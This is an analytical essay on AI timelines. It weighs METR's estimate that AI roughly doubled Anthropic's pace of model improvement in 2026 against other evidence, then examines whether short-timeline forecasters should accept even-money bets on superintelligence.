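If AI is already making AI research much faster, the feedback loop behind the early dates may have begun, and if it isn't, those dates lose much of their support. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal records in the autumn of 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR also thought AI probably caused most of the speedup. The estimate changed many median forecasts that month.

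### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and headcount, estimates of how efficient training had become, and Anthropic's spending on running AI agents. They neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use released models for free. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

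The main public measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's version contains more coding and multi-step tasks, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top end. METR estimates that AECI rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as it had before, or about two years of earlier progress per year. Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October. Without the unreleased models, the data could also fit a single jump in the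 spring of 2026, followed by progress at the old pace.

METR's 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 figure is 1.5 to 2.8, but this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from other developers, it got 1.4. The gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, adds that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. That explanation becomes weaker the longer a company keeps up the pace after catching up.

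METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration still under way in October. If the overall pace has doubled, AI accounts for a speed-up of 1.7 or 1.8 times. That figure is about 1.2 if the overall pace has risen 1.3 times, and about 2.5 if it has tripled. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought other things had played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, but the staff had no agreed view. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, found that greater spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. The 80% estimate is therefore the weakest of METR's main figures, though it matters most for a feedback loop.

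It is also the hardest to check. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

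Zvi infers that METR's hidden case is stronger than its public one. He may be right, but METR also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A better reason to trust the estimate is that Anthropic had been more cautious in public than METR, whereas a company that only wanted to impress investors would probably have published a higher figure. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version put the central estimate just below a factor of two and called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

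### More code and faster progress

AI companies publish several figures for how much AI helps them, and the figures measure different things.

| What somebody measured | When | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Code contributed per engineer at Anthropic, compared with 2021–2024 | April–June 2026 | 8 times |
| How much faster Anthropic staff say the best internal model makes their own work | October 2026 | 12 times |
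| How much more valuable AI users say it makes their work, in a METR survey | March 2026 | 2 times |
| Growth of Anthropic's capability index, compared with its earlier growth | Year to October 2026 | 1.9 times |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) considered how much the rise would mean for research if each line were as good and as concise as before. Every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, though others at METR disagreed.

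Suppose a researcher used to spend half of each day coding, and every experiment needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could run only twice as many experiments and would need only twice as much code. So an eightfold rise in code means people are using code differently. If the extra code is useful but brings diminishing returns, output might rise by a factor of the square root of eight, or 2.8. A commenter on Kwa's post suggested a less impressive explanation, that people test more ideas because testing is easy but find good ones about as often as before. An Anthropic researcher similarly told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now try far more of them.

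Self-reports are no easier to interpret. The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very weak evidence. In the survey results METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but most of the measures of value were between 1.4 and 2. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group, possibly because they remembered an earlier trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers down. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a follow-up trial in which newer models sped programmers up. That trial probably underestimated the effect, because some programmers refused to take part or withheld some of their work.

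Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, works backwards in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) to estimate how much faster researchers must be working if overall progress has doubled in speed. Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms, and growth in compute didn't speed up, so algorithms must account for all of the extra progress. If they used to supply half of the total, they must now be improving three times as fast, and if they supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times. Better algorithms require both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the labour multiplier must be the square of the algorithmic speedup, so improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy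 ideas faster.

Cotra's tenfold gain is close to the twelvefold gain in the polls, but the agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the polls are poor evidence and Cotra's figure is sensitive to its assumptions. If labour accounted for 70% of algorithmic progress instead of half, improving algorithms three times as fast would take only 4.8 times the labour. Still, any plausible assumption requires much more than a twofold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that even for a fourfold gain, AI would have to be as useful as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. In the spring of 2026, Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI had achieved this. If METR is right about the overall pace and AI's share of it, AI probably had achieved it by October.

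### Success on real work

Naam draws the opposite lesson from data published by two of Anthropic's competitors. In September OpenAI published monthly figures for January to July on how often its AI succeeded at tasks of different lengths in the company's own work, and it extended them in November. Google DeepMind released similar figures for a single period. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam calculated the OpenAI figure after allowing for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools. Time horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

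Part of the gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who already knows the code might be up to ten times as fast. Naam acknowledges this but attributes the rest to the benchmarks' bias towards tidy tasks.

If the gap stays at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, it would delay the forecasts by only about 20 months, assuming time horizons double every four months. Some forecasters had already allowed for most of it. In April 2025, Lifland treated six months of a company's real work as equivalent to ten years on METR's kind of task, a factor of 20. Replacing 20 with 33 adds less than one doubling, or about three months.

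AI can speed up research even if its time horizon is short. Suppose a person has ten 16-minute tasks, which would take 160 minutes to do alone. If AI does eight of them correctly, and the person spends two minutes checking each of the ten results and then redoes the two failures, the work takes the person 52 minutes, about a third as long. METR's interviewees said that Anthropic's acceleration came mainly from this kind of assistance and not from AI working alone, so Naam's figures and METR's estimate can both be right.

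Naam's stronger point is that the gap between benchmark scores and success on real work is widening. If real-work success keeps improving more slowly, no fixed correction will make the forecasts accurate. Researchers may be giving better models vaguer and harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement, and Naam's allowance for vague requests may not capture that change over time. But METR's caveats support him. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR said the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, which software can grade, and might not extend to messier ones. Anthropic hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so nobody outside the company can compare its success on real work with its index.

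### Google DeepMind's two statements

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and greater investment in its organization. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) covers an interview published on November 29, in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that AI helping to build its successors, which he called recursive self-improvement, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

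The October report is the best public counterexample to METR's study. It covers a company of comparable ability that also uses AI heavily, and it fits Narayanan's argument that a team can automate most of its coding without moving much faster. If AI had removed 12% of the coding work without speeding up the rest, coding would have been only 1.14 times as fast.

But AI could be contributing a lot even if the pace is steady. Good ideas become harder to find, so progress would slow if research effort stayed the same. AI may have prevented such a slowdown, and comparing an index only with its own past can't show whether it did. For the same reason, AI's contribution at Anthropic could be larger than the acceleration there. The two companies may also differ in how they use AI or in what their indexes contain.

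Kavukcuoglu's remark could mean that the effect became visible within a few weeks, or that AI had been helping all along without raising the pace above the old trend. He gave no measurement, so his remark isn't reason enough to discard the October figures, but it does make them a weaker basis for expecting Google DeepMind to stay on its old trend.

The other companies' usage figures show that researchers are handing far more work to AI, but they too leave open how much sooner the next model will be ready. Patel (2026) notes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that the top 10% of OpenAI's researchers by AI use went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day in early summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

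### Computing power and research taste

A doubled pace of research doesn't sustain itself, because ideas become harder to find. If research effort had to grow by 50% a year to keep progress steady before AI helped, then at twice the pace, which uses up two years' worth of ideas each year, it must grow by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. If hiring and new chips still supply only the first 1.5, AI's contribution has to grow by 50% a year to maintain that pace. Progress accelerates if AI's contribution grows faster than that, and falls back towards the old rate if it grows more slowly. In Anthropic's polls, the reported gain from AI doubled over a few months of 2026, which would be more than enough if the polls are even roughly right about the trend.

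The usual reason to expect the growth to stop is that AI can multiply researchers but can't conjure up chips for their experiments. How much this matters depends on how well labour can make up for scarce computing power. Write L for research labour and C for the computing power available for experiments, both set to 1 before AI helped. A formula like the one the AI Futures Project uses for coding tasks gives the speed of research as

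speed = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The closer ρ is to zero, the more easily one input can replace the other. Cotra's calculation uses the limiting case of zero, where the formula becomes the square root of L × C. If C stays at 1, the results are:

| ρ | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | No limit |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2 |

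The four cases differ by less than a factor of two with ten times the labour, which is well within the uncertainty of METR's estimate, but with unlimited labour they range from a doubling to no limit. Even a perfect measurement of today's speed-up would therefore be little help in predicting where it will stop. The last row looks unlikely if Cotra is right that algorithms are already improving two to three times as fast, but the row above it would allow only a little more acceleration.

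METR looked for such limits and found no evidence that algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding. The table also holds C fixed, but in practice companies keep buying chips, and more efficient software lets them run more experiments on the chips they have.

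Better research taste would also get more research out of scarce chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The AI designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran every experiment. The paper compared the results with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, so on that trend AI had matched those attempts three to four months before Opus 5.5.

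This is strong evidence against the claim that AI has no research taste. On tasks like these, using Opus 5.5 to choose experiments helps as much as having more than twice the chips. The result is weaker evidence about the taste needed to commit a company's budget for a year to one research direction. There were only eight tasks, and the best researchers at the leading companies may well be better than the experts who took part. The result is also hard to reconcile with the simulations that Lifland and colleagues kept because they matched METR's estimate. In the middle simulation, AI's taste in September 2026 only equalled that of a median researcher at a leading company. If AI had surpassed the best human researchers at choosing experiments of every kind, Anthropic's pace would probably have more than doubled. TasteVal most likely measures only part of that skill.

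Toby Ord had observed that AI was beginning to automate mathematical proof but showed very little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel thinks this gap may matter less than people suppose, because mathematicians want new concepts for their own sake, while AI companies only want to know whether a training method works. He cites an AI researcher, Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas. An AI that kept trying combinations might find many such inventions. But the example relies on hindsight. Many other combinations looked just as promising at the time, and testing them all would have taken a great deal of computing power.

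### One starting speed, several dates

The title of METR's assessment refers to October 2026, and forecasters have to add their own guess about what happens next. A small calculation shows how much depends on that guess. Suppose progress in mid-November 2026 runs at twice the old pace, and that one milestone is four years away at the old pace and a harder one is ten years away. Let t be the time in years since then. In the rising case, the pace doubles every year, so it is 2 × 2^t. In the constant case it stays at 2. In the fading case, the part above the old pace halves every year, so the pace is 1 + 2^(−t). Adding up the progress gives these dates:

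| After November 2026 | Milestone 4 years away | Milestone 10 years away |
|---|---|---|
| The pace rises | February 2028 | January 2029 |
| The pace is constant | November 2028 | November 2031 |
| The speed-up fades | August 2029 | June 2035 |
| The speed-up ends at once | November 2030 | November 2036 |

For the nearer milestone, the rising and fading cases are 18 months apart. Uncertainty about today's speed matters slightly more, because a constant pace of 3 would give March 2028 and a constant pace of 1.3 would give December 2029, 21 months later. For the harder milestone, the rising and fading cases are more than six years apart. METR's study is therefore much more informative about when AI might take over AI research than about when superintelligence might follow. Cotra's warning that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year assumes that the acceleration compounds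 faster than in the first row. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, treats the same sensitivity as a reason to prepare for a very fast 2027 without making it the baseline.

### What to look for in 2027

Several of these measurements will be repeated or could be, and the two sides should expect different results.

| Measurement | Result that would favour early dates | Result that would favour later dates |
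|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability index, including unreleased models | It rises faster than in the year to October 2026 | It falls back towards its earlier rate |
| The same calculation with all developers' models | The acceleration grows from 1.4 times towards 2 | It stays near 1.4 or shrinks |
| Google DeepMind's internal index | It rises above its steady trend without an unusual increase in chips or staff | It stays on the trend while AI takes over more of the work |
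| Length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at OpenAI | About three hours by December 2027 | About 35 minutes by then |
| Efficiency with experimental compute, as in TasteVal | It keeps doubling every few months, on longer and less tidy problems too | It levels off, or the advantage disappears on such problems |
| AI's part in training new models | AI makes major contributions to the most important stages on its own | People still have to direct those stages |

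The figures for OpenAI start from 16 minutes in October 2026. A doubling time of four months would produce three hours, and a doubling time of a year would produce roughly 35 minutes.

A year of data from the capability indexes may not be enough to show whether the speed-up is rising, constant or fading. In the example above, the 12 months from November 2026 would bring as much progress as 2.9 years at the old pace if the speed-up rises, 2 years if it is constant and 1.7 years if it fades. METR's interval for the past year runs from 1.5 to 2.8. A measurement that imprecise could probably identify a steep rise but couldn't distinguish a constant speed-up from a fading one. A deliberate slowdown by the companies would also lower the indexes, even without any bottlenecks. It would have less effect on the success rates on real work and the tests of research taste, as long as companies keep publishing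 them.

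## Whether someone with short timelines should accept an even-money bet on superintelligence

Until those measurements are in, forecasters face no penalty for naming an early date. Some economists think people who make public predictions should bet money on them, partly because losing hurts.

### The case for betting on beliefs

Shortly before the 2012 US presidential election, Nate Silver, whose model made Barack Obama the likely winner, offered one of his critics a bet. The public editor of *The New York Times*, which hosted Silver's blog, thought betting inappropriate for a journalist. In Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), the economist Alex Tabarrok replied that she had treated betting as unseemly without offering an argument against it. He wanted the paper to go further and bet part of Silver's salary at the odds his model implied, picking a side at random and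 not telling him which until after the election. Silver would then have had no reason to want either candidate to win, but a bad forecast would have cost him money, because other people would have accepted only the bets on which his odds were too generous.

To agree on a bet, two people have to decide what would count as the event, when the deadline is and who will judge. They often discover that they were using a word differently. Each should then either accept the odds on offer or admit to a probability at which those odds look bad. The result is also a record that neither can reinterpret later, although, as with the forecasts for 2027, a single result may be only modest evidence for one person's view over the other's.

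Bryan Caplan, another economist, takes the strongest position. In Econlib's *The most profound way I changed my mind* (2016), he recalls that he used to think people who bet were fools, and adds, "Now I think people who don't bet are knaves." He doesn't accept investments as a substitute for betting, because the owner of an index fund is betting on economic policy, the resilience of the economy and the reward for taking risks at once, while a bet can isolate one claim (Caplan 2009).

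One of Caplan's readers answered that willingness to bet depends on how much people dislike risk as well as on how confident they are. Economists commonly assume that a person's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of their wealth. If so, someone with savings of $50,000 needs a 55% chance of winning before an even-money bet of $10,000 is worthwhile, and someone with $20,000 needs 63%. For a $100 bet, either of them needs barely more than 50%. Other people just don't like betting. Another contributor to Econlib compares the pressure to bet to boys daring a friend to pull a girl's ponytail and calling him afraid when he refuses, although he may have refused only out of politeness.

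A small stake avoids the problem of risk but proves less. A commenter on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* asked what a large bet achieves that $50 against $250 doesn't. The reply was that small bets are a cheap way to send a signal, but larger ones force people to take some care.

The reasoning so far assumes that a dollar is worth the same whichever side wins. That was reasonable for Silver's bet, since the election was not going to change what money could buy, but it is much less reasonable for a bet on superintelligence.

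### Vasco Grilo's offer

In *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (2025), Vasco Grilo, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, offered a bet to anyone who expected superintelligence much sooner than the median AI expert did. If the Metaculus question on superintelligent AI, which covers physical as well as mental tasks, resolved by the end of 2028, he would pay $10,000 the month after. If it didn't, the other person would pay him $10,000 in January 2029. If the question resolved ambiguously, neither side would pay. Both amounts would rise with US consumer prices from January 2025.

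Grilo expected to give his winnings away and assumed that the other person might do the same. He listed three conditions under which the bet would, on average, make no difference to the good that person's donations did:

- Their median date for superintelligence, as Metaculus defines it, was the end of 2028.
- They were as likely to receive the money if they won as he was if he won.
- A dollar given to the best cause they knew of would do as much good after a win as after a loss.

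Anybody who thought a condition failed could propose a later deadline.

Grilo had tried similar terms on Kokotajlo in the comments on *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion between Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil. He first proposed a bet on energy. Kokotajlo's median date for humanity to use 1,000 times as much energy was 2031. Grilo assumed a constant growth rate from 2023, calculated that consumption would have to be about 32 times as high by 2027, and offered to bet €10,000 that it would be lower. Kokotajlo replied that he expected the growth to come later, from robots designed by a superintelligence, and that his median for 2027 was the same as Grilo's.

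Grilo then proposed a bet on superintelligence itself. Kokotajlo expected AGI around 2027 and superintelligence within a year of that. Grilo took this to mean a median of mid-2028 and set the deadline at the end of that year to give Kokotajlo a small advantage. If the yearly chance of superintelligence arriving were constant from January 2025, a median of mid-2028 would imply a probability of about 55% by the end of 2028. The bet would then have been worth about $940 to Kokotajlo on average, assuming that winning a dollar mattered as much to him as losing one.

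### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo didn't think he should accept such a bet, because a dollar he received after Metaculus had announced superintelligence might be worth orders of magnitude less to him than one he had before. He asked Grilo to imagine a bet on whether the US government will announce that a nuclear war with Russia and China is under way and advise everybody to seek shelter. Someone who thought this 60% likely would still have no reason to bet on it, because $10,000 would be of no use to them moments after the announcement. He concluded that no bet of this kind could be rational for both him and Grilo.

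Grilo answered that his conditions were about purchasing power, which is what matters to a winner who gives the money away. He agreed that the prize would add less to the personal welfare of someone superintelligence had already made rich. But he argued that donors should move money from the years and causes where it does less good to those where it does more, until an extra dollar does equal good everywhere. If Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, thought a dollar would do more good in 2025 than in 2029, it should spend more in 2025 and less in 2029. So anyone who refused the bet on charitable grounds had to explain which decisions the big funders were getting wrong.

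Kokotajlo replied that charity is nowhere near that efficient. Another reader, responding to Grilo's post, said that Open Philanthropy seemed to have too few people to assess technical AI grants, so private donors might find good projects now that it would be able to fund in a few years. Grilo said that this, too, amounted to accusing Open Philanthropy of a mistake, because it could hire more people.

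Grilo's argument would fail even if funders were perfectly efficient. In 2025 a funder must decide how much to keep for 2029 without knowing whether superintelligence will have arrived by then. The best it can do is make a dollar spent now as useful as a dollar kept will be on average. If the two outcomes are equally likely, a dollar kept might do 0.2 units of good after superintelligence and 1.8 without it, for an average of 1. Moving money between years can't close the gap between 0.2 and 1.8. A bet could, but the funder would want one that paid out if superintelligence had not arrived.

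Grilo also disputed the comparison with nuclear war. He thought the period just after the announcement would be more like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when people could still greatly reduce the expected damage. He found it extreme to say that donations would do no good at all, since people could donate to AIs even if AI outperformed humans at everything for the same cost. Kokotajlo said he was claiming only that money would do less good then than it could have done with some time left before superintelligence, because people would already have made most of the important decisions about AI safety by the time Metaculus was convinced. He thought the same, less strongly, about misuse of AI and about who ends up with power over it.

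I think Kokotajlo has the better of this exchange, mostly because of the question they were using.

The Cuban comparison doesn't fit this bet, because the bet pays only after AI has met the whole Metaculus definition and the media and historians have agreed that it has, rather than at the start of a crisis. The demanding definition makes the early side less likely to win before the deadline and delays any payout until the winner can do less with the money.

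Kokotajlo has given fuller reasons for not saving money to spend after AGI. The new economy might not use money, a war or a loss of control might wipe out people's savings, or whoever controls the AI might redistribute them. If none of that happens, even small savings may buy nearly everything a person wants, and owning a whole planet isn't much better than owning half of one, though he granted an exception when somebody pointed out that twice the resources might buy twice the lifespan. Donors would also face far more competition after AGI. By his rough figures, people are now spending billions of dollars to influence how AI turns out, but afterwards they will have perhaps a hundred trillion to spend on influence.

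A reader who thought this too strong assumed that donors would give about $10 billion to AI safety before the decisive moment, and that another $10 billion would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point. A $1 million donation would then reduce the risk by about one in a million. The reader thought saving the money would be better only if the reduction were below about one in 100 million, and so estimated that giving it now was about 100 times better. The inputs are guesses, and the reader expected other reasonable people to reach the opposite conclusion. But since a critic of Kokotajlo's argument arrived at a factor of 100, a factor of ten isn't an extreme assumption.

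### Late resolution, unpaid winnings and the end of Metaculus

Other readers objected to the terms of the bet. One imagined a superintelligence that exists in 2027, quietly does harder and harder work through 2028 and 2029, and is not generally recognized until 2030. Grilo would win the bet despite having been badly wrong. On the assumptions that gave Kokotajlo a 55% chance of winning, a one-year lag between superintelligence arriving and the question resolving reduces his chance to 45%, and a three-year lag reduces it to 18%.

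Metaculus might also close before 2029, perhaps because of stricter gambling laws, or it might remove or reword the question. Under the original terms, Grilo won if the question never resolved, so only the person betting on early superintelligence bore the risk of the site closing. Grilo was willing to cancel the bet if the criteria changed, unless both sides wanted to continue. Another commenter noticed that the question is really about how long superintelligence will take to follow "weakly general" AI. If nobody can agree when the weaker AI arrived, Metaculus might have to call the result ambiguous, even if superintelligence clearly exists. Grilo replied that the bet would then lapse. That is fair to both sides, but it makes the bet less attractive to anyone who has to spend time negotiating it.

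Careful drafting can deal with most of these problems. Two people could name a judge to decide after the deadline whether superintelligence had existed before it, and cancel the bet if the judge can't act. But drafting can't do much about the risk of not being paid. One commenter, who thought superintelligence would probably be bad news, summed up the offer as a choice between being dead with $10,000 and being alive without it. Having a third party hold both stakes would help if the loser refused to pay, but not if everyone were dead.

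People with early dates disagree about how large this risk is. In her predictions for 2026 on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra put the chance of AI that beats top experts in every field by the end of the year at 5%, and the chance that people would irrecoverably lose control of AI at 0.5%. By those figures, if such an AI arrived that year, the chance of also losing control within the year would be at most about 10%, though control might be lost later. Kokotajlo is more pessimistic. He told Patel in November 2026 that he didn't expect everybody to be dead in a couple of years, but that people would probably have lost control by then unless AI companies slowed down substantially.

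### How likely superintelligence has to be

Let p be the chance that the early side wins, and q the chance that it then receives the money. If the late side is certain to receive its money when it wins, the expected gain per dollar staked is

p × q − (1 − p).

Grilo used this formula to show that a later deadline could make up for some risk of not being paid. If p is 60% and q is 80%, the expected gain is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.08, or $800 on a stake of $10,000. He allowed for the same risk in a bet of his own, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, in which he paid in advance. He calculated that the bet was worthwhile if he could expect to receive at least 60% of the repayment.

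Kokotajlo's objection requires one more number. Let v be the value of a dollar after superintelligence, compared with a dollar at the deadline if superintelligence hasn't arrived. The early side should accept an even-money bet if

p × q × v > 1 − p,

which is the same as

p > 1 / (1 + q × v).

The minimum p for accepting the bet depends only on the product of q, the chance of being paid, and v, the relative value of the money. Someone who is sure of being paid but thinks the money will be worth a tenth as much needs the same p as someone who sees a 50% chance of being paid in money worth a fifth as much. In both cases the product is 0.1, and p has to exceed 91%.

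The next table shows how this changes the deadline. It assumes a median two years away and a constant yearly chance of superintelligence, which works out to about 29%. The last column keeps the deadline at the median and shows how much the other person would have to stake instead.

| q × v | Chance of winning needed at even money | Deadline needed at even money | Stake needed against $1 at the median date |
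|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 years | $1 |
| 0.8 | 56% | 2.3 years | $1.25 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 3.2 years | $2 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 4.6 years | $4 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 6.9 years | $10 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 13.3 years | $100 |

The seven-year figure assumes a constant yearly chance, which favors the person betting on early arrival because it leaves little probability for distant dates. Real forecasts have longer tails. In March 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 10% probability to dates after 2050 for AI that only matches top experts. If q × v was 0.1, he needed an even-money deadline later than 2050, although his median was 2030. A bet with such a deadline would hardly test his forecast, since many people who think he is wrong would also expect superintelligence by then.

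The probability in the formula must also be the probability of the event in the contract. Kokotajlo now gives AI a more than 50% chance of improving itself past every human expert before 2029. He should give a lower probability to Metaculus resolving its question by then, because the question also requires physical skills and public recognition, and because a deliberate slowdown would count against him. Even if that probability were 60%, he should refuse an even-money bet unless q × v was above 0.67.

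Grilo's original offer left even less room for the prize to lose value. At 55%, it would have been a bad bet for anyone who expected the prize to keep less than about 83% of its value. Commenting on a forum post of *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo and colleagues, Grilo repeated that he would bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. He accepted that this doesn't work for people who think doom or utopia is certain soon after AGI, but called that a "super extreme view". However, a forecaster who expects to lose only a fifth of the prize's value, through the risk of not being paid or because money will matter less, also has reason to refuse.

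### Better odds instead of a later deadline

Grilo offered to move the deadline, but he could have improved the odds instead. In his earlier exchange with Kokotajlo, he had assumed a 90% chance of winning a similar bet. At that probability, an even-money bet of $10,000 would have been worth $8,000 to him on average, compared with at most $940 to Kokotajlo, so he had a lot of room to offer better odds.

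Suppose the early side puts the chance of superintelligence by the deadline at 60%, with q × v at 0.1, while the late side puts it at 10% and expects that, if it loses, it will pay in full and the money will be worth as much as it is now. To break even, the early side needs the late side to stake at least $6.67 for every $1 it stakes itself. The late side can stake up to $9 per $1 before it expects to lose money. If the early side stakes $1,000 against the late side's $8,000, the early side expects to gain the equivalent of $80 and the late side $100. So Kokotajlo was right that an even-money bet wouldn't suit both sides, but other odds might have.

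If q × v is only 0.05, the early side needs more than $13 per dollar. The late side finds that too high only because it counts its own payment at full value. If it agreed with Kokotajlo that money would matter much less after superintelligence, it would also think its own losses mattered less. Two people who use the same nonzero q × v can always find odds that suit them both, as long as the early side gives superintelligence the higher probability. They fail to find a bet when they disagree about what money will be worth as well as about when superintelligence will come.

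Long odds have practical drawbacks. At 100 to 1, someone willing to risk $10,000 can win only $100, and the larger the promised payment, the more reason the early side has to doubt that they will receive it. The usual alternative is for the late side to pay in advance, so that the early side can spend the money while it is still useful.

### When a refusal is consistent

Grilo had written to several prominent people who worry about AI, without success. He thought the most likely explanation was that people don't really believe in short timelines. But a sincere forecaster with a 60% probability and a q × v of 0.5 would refuse an even-money bet, and so would someone who was only pretending to expect superintelligence soon. The refusals are therefore no evidence of whether the people Grilo wrote to were sincere.

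Someone who expects superintelligence can even rationally bet against it. If they give it a 60% probability and q × v is 0.1, they have a 40% chance of winning full-value money and a 60% chance of losing money that they may never have to pay and would hardly miss. At even money, a $10,000 bet has an expected value to them of $3,400. A reader of Caplan's post described the trick of predicting one thing in public and betting on another, so as to win something either way. For superintelligence this needn't be hypocrisy, but it means that nobody can infer a forecast from a bet without knowing what the bettor thinks money will be worth.

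The discount should also affect a person's decisions outside the bet. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) writes that he has never met anybody who expects AI to destroy the world and who claims to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last few years. This is a fair challenge to somebody who is nearly certain of that outcome, but a weaker one to somebody who gives it a 50% chance and so sees a 50% chance of having to repay the loan. Kokotajlo had done some of what his argument implies. His family hadn't paid off its student loans, and he had bought a car on credit over the longest period available instead of paying cash. He said he would gladly take a low-interest $10,000 loan if somebody offered him one, but hadn't looked into how to get one.

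He had also made several small bets on AGI, about $1,000 in total, in which the other person paid first. He didn't think these bets were rational, because an ordinary loan would have been a better deal, but said he made them to prove he was serious. When Grilo suggested another, he answered that he had already given up money for that purpose several times. In 2025 his group took an even-money bet of $100 with Diego Basch on whether AI would reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028, as Kokotajlo and colleagues announced. That milestone should come before superintelligence, while money still has most of its value. These bets are good evidence that he objected to the terms of Grilo's bet, not to having his forecast tested.

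Forecasters can also stake their opinions instead of money, so that it doesn't matter what a dollar will be worth. In *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo and Erdil picked an event on which they disagreed sharply. Kokotajlo is a philosopher who doesn't code but has many ideas for machine-learning experiments, and the event was AI assistants becoming able to replace the engineers he would need to run most of those experiments. He thought this would probably happen within four years, and Erdil thought it probably wouldn't happen within 15. They agreed that if it happened within four years, Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's position, and that otherwise Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's.

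Refusing to bet starts to shield a forecast from being tested when the forecaster rejects all terms. Someone who says money will lose its value after superintelligence can still estimate how much, and that estimate determines the odds they should accept. If they also reject those odds, bets on earlier milestones, and tests that cost nothing, their stated reason no longer explains their refusal. The same applies to a doubter who will bet only at even money. The doubter would win in an ordinary world, where the money is worth having, and would lose, if at all, in a world where the loss may hardly matter, so they can usually afford to offer better odds.

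## Bets in which the pessimist is paid first

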